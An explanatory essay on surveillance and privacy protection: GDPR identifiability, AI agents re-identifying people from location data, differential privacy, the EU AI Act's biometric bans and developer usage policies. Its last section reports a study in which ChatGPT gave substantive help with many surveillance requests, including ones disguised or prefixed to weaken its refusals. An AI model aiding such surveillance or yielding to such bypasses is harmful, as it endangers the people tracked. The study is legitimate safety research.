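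Political pressure can sometimes limit surveillance without a new law. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives cancelled a contract for a tool that tracks phones without a warrant after lawmakers raised concerns, according to ABC News' *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (2026). But lawmakers can object only to purchases they know about. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) therefore calls on Congress to make agencies disclose what they buy and how they use it. The bills would not stop a private company from buying the same data.

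### When data without names are still personal

European law restrains analysis more directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process this data. The GDPR does not restrict the analysis of truly anonymous data.

Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, people are identifiable if someone is "reasonably likely" to use some means to identify them, which includes singling them out. Relevant factors include cost, time and the technology available. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice added that a method does not count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort. In a 2025 case about a European banking agency, the court accepted that records with the names replaced by codes may be personal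 data for the organisation that has the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone.

Because the test considers the cost of identifying someone, data can become personal when identification gets cheaper, even if the data stays the same. Thees and colleagues spent an average of $2.24 per attempt when their agents tried to name 43 volunteers from location records. The agents named 18 correctly, at about $5 per correct name. If a human investigator charging $50 an hour had needed three hours per attempt and succeeded equally often, each correct name would have cost about $360. A court might call $360 per name disproportionate for a file of strangers, but it would struggle to say the same of $5.

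The volunteers were easier to find online than most people. In the earlier example where public sources could identify only 100 people in 1,000, each correct name would cost about $31, which is still cheap, though an investigator would also have to deal with many wrong names. Thees and colleagues conclude only that agents strengthen the case for treating such records as personal data, which seems right. They add that what brokers sell as anonymised is mostly pseudonymised, with names removed but detailed movements left in.

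When a test for anonymity changes with technology, published data may not stay anonymous. A university could release a file that was anonymous by the standards of 2015 and learn ten years later that a cheap program can identify the people in it. By then, it could not recall the copies. US immigration officials could not even find every copy of the Medicaid data within their own agency.

The GDPR also exempts or permits a good deal of surveillance. It does not cover national security, and a separate EU directive governs police use of personal data. A company that has valid consent may analyse personal data in ways that would surprise its customers.

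### What technical protection costs

#### Coarser locations

Making location records less precise is a simple way to protect them, but it gives little protection against a former partner who knows a woman's routine. In the simplified model of a million people, where each known point fits 1% of them, an average of 0.01 other people match all four points. If the publisher uses larger areas, so that each point fits 10%, 100 others match four points, but only 0.01 match eight. Making the data ten times coarser therefore doubles the number of points that someone needs to know.

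De Montjoye and colleagues found a similarly discouraging result in real data in 2013. The share of people who could be singled out from known location points fell roughly with the tenth root of the data's resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce that share by only about a fifth.

Coarse data offer better protection against someone who starts without a name. The agents that Thees and colleagues tested needed a home address, and a square kilometre of a city contains thousands of addresses. However, coarse data cannot be used to answer detailed questions. A planner can still count commuters between two districts but cannot tell which bus stop they use.

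#### Processing on the device

Another option is to leave the data on people's phones, as Google did with Location History. That change limits surveillance more than a rule against misuse could, because the company cannot hand over records it doesn't have. The NHS contact-tracing app followed the same principle.

But these limits usually take a useful function away from somebody. Health officials in England and Wales could not follow up with people the app had warned. Police can no longer use Google's records to identify an unknown robber, as they did in Virginia, although they can still get a warrant to search a known suspect's phone. Users also have to back up their own location history if they want to keep it when a phone breaks.

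Federated learning lets a company train an AI model on users' messages or movements without collecting them. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only its changes, which a server combines. Those changes can still reveal something about the data, so developers often add random noise.

#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about such noise. It limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person, by making the result almost as probable as it would have been without that person's data. Formally, a procedure *M* satisfies it if

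Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

for every set of possible results *S* and every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's records. The number *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller is stronger. In terms of the odds formula for faces and gaits, e^*ε* is the highest likelihood ratio that any result can have. If *ε* is 0.1, seeing the result can raise the odds that a particular person is in the data by at most 11%. If *ε* is 1, it can multiply them by up to 2.7, and if *ε* is 10, by up to 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

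Suppose a phone company publishes the number of phones in each square of a city for every hour of one day. Each person appears in 24 of these counts. To protect the person's whole day, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 24/*ε* to every count.

| Phones in the square | Average error if *ε* = 1 | Average error if *ε* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 24% |
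| 20 | 120% | 1,200% |

The added noise makes counts for a village useless but has little effect on the usefulness of those for a busy station. Publishing a month of hourly counts with the same overall protection would take 30 times as much noise. This method is therefore awkward for location data, because each person contributes so many points.

The guarantee covers only what the company publishes. Its staff can still look at the original records, and so can an agency that obtains them. The guarantee also doesn't hide facts about groups. If the data show that people who visit a certain clinic every week usually have kidney disease, anyone can infer that a neighbour who goes there every week probably has it, even if the neighbour was never in the data.

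### Protected data and continued surveillance

*You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) argues that privacy-preserving techniques can support surveillance even when they work as intended. Data protection law typically imposes duties on whoever processes personal data. A company that never holds the raw data, or holds only anonymous results, may avoid many of these duties and still obtain a model it can use on people.

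The objection applies to combining data too. Cryptographic methods let two companies find out which customers they share and analyse the combined records without showing each other their files. For example, one company might know who saw an advertisement and the other who bought the product. Yew and colleagues cite a deal in which such methods let Google and Mastercard combine data about their users.

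Suppose a phone maker uses federated learning to train a model that predicts pregnancy, so no health record leaves any phone. The company then installs the model on every phone and has it report which owners are probably pregnant. This is surveillance of all the owners by Sparrow and Hatherley's definition, because the company deliberately examines a population. Federated learning does not prevent this use of the model.

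The techniques are defensible if the company would otherwise have collected everyone's records and trained the same model, with the added risk of a leak. This defense fails if the project was legally or commercially possible only because of the techniques, and outsiders can rarely tell which is the case.

Yew and colleagues do not reject the techniques. They describe a study of pay gaps in Boston in which institutions contributed wage data through similar cryptography. The organisers announced beforehand what they would calculate, and the institutions supplied the data for that purpose. The cryptography kept each employer's figures secret, but it was the agreement that restricted what anyone could do with the result.

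### The EU's rules on biometric alerts

The EU's AI Act (2024) restricts some kinds of automatic identification even when the data is well protected. It bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in places open to the public, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to locate suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

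Even then, a national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop and delete the data.

London's system would have trouble meeting these conditions if Britain were in the EU. Its watchlists include people whom officers stop only to check that they are obeying a court order, and none of the Act's exceptions covers that. But the Act does more to limit when police can scan faces than how many faces they scan, because a camera searching for one abducted child still has to examine every face that passes.

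The EU AI Act's ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces covers only police use and only identification without a significant delay. Police may search recorded footage the next day under looser conditions. They can look for a suspect in any crime, not just the ones the Act lists, and can ask for authorisation up to 48 hours afterwards. Shops that scan customers' faces must instead comply with the GDPR's rules on biometric data. The Act does not apply to systems used solely for national security or defence.

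The Act also bans AI that infers emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not use a camera to score how cheerful a cashier looks, but may use one to detect that a driver is falling asleep, since the Act does not count tiredness as an emotion. The ban doesn't cover software that checks pupils' essays for signs of distress, because the text of an essay is not biometric data. It also doesn't cover customers in shops or travellers at border posts.

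Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Many permitted systems, including those that monitor workers' performance, count as high-risk and must meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, without suspending the bans.

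Under the high-risk duties, the people overseeing a system must be aware of automation bias. Two of them must also separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police. In London, officers' review failed to prevent six of ten mistaken stops. If a second reviewer were equally good and judged independently, about 36% of false alerts would get past both, instead of 60% getting past one. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because two people looking at the same pair of similar faces tend to make the same mistake.

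### Limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions made after an alert. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to reconsider the decision and can contest it.

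An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice made this harder in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), about a German company that calculates credit scores. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

Article 22 still does not restrict most alerts. A hospital can have software flag nurses for unusual morphine withdrawals, provided that someone really investigates before the hospital acts. The article also does not help people who change their behaviour to avoid being flagged, because nobody makes a decision about them. A separate directive applies a similar rule to police.

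### Developers' terms and model refusals

AI companies can restrict surveillance where the law does not. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit real-time biometric identification in public for law enforcement and inferring emotions at work or school. The EU's AI Act has similar prohibitions, but OpenAI's also apply to customers outside Europe. However, a developer can change its terms or negotiate exceptions, and a powerful customer may refuse them, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's.

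A company can enforce limits on the use of its AI only when it notices violations. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, reports that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China, after they had already received some help from ChatGPT in fixing the code of a tool for monitoring social media for human rights protests. Finding such users also requires a company to monitor what its customers type.

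A model can also refuse a request. Hussain's October 2026 study tested this with 110 surveillance-related requests, sent to the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. Half were in plain language, and half were disguised in ways that earlier research had found to get around refusals. A person judged whether each answer gave substantive help.

ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%). When the researchers repeated the other 22 with a fixed introduction meant to weaken the model's refusals, it helped with eight more. It helped with 40 of the 55 disguised requests (73%). The two sets contained different tasks, so the gap between the two rates does not measure how well disguising a request works.

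| Category | Requests | Substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Systems combining several categories | 12 | 11 (92%) |
| Planning surveillance infrastructure | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Targeting individuals | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Inferring private traits | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| Writing surveillance code | 17 | 11 (65%) |
| Planning automated surveillance | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 8 (44%) |

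Of the 40 answers that helped with disguised requests, 35 neither mentioned a legal or ethical concern nor suggested an alternative that would protect privacy.

These rates describe Hussain's requests, not how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The model answered each form of a request only once, and OpenAI did not disclose which version was in use. Two AI models' labels for the same answers mostly matched the human reviewer's, so the labels seem fairly reliable. But a substantive answer may not tell an experienced engineer anything new.

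Some of the requests also resembled ordinary work. A shopping centre and a secret police force may ask much the same question about where to put cameras, and a model that always refused to answer it could not help the shopping centre. This may be why infrastructure requests had one of the highest rates of help and disinformation requests the lowest, since the wording of a request for propaganda usually makes its purpose clear.

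An agent's task can be equally ambiguous. Thees and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify the people in the location records. Their volunteers had consented, but a stalker could also claim to have consent, and the model would have no reliable way to check. The researchers expect others to turn to open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The developer then cannot see their requests or close their accounts.
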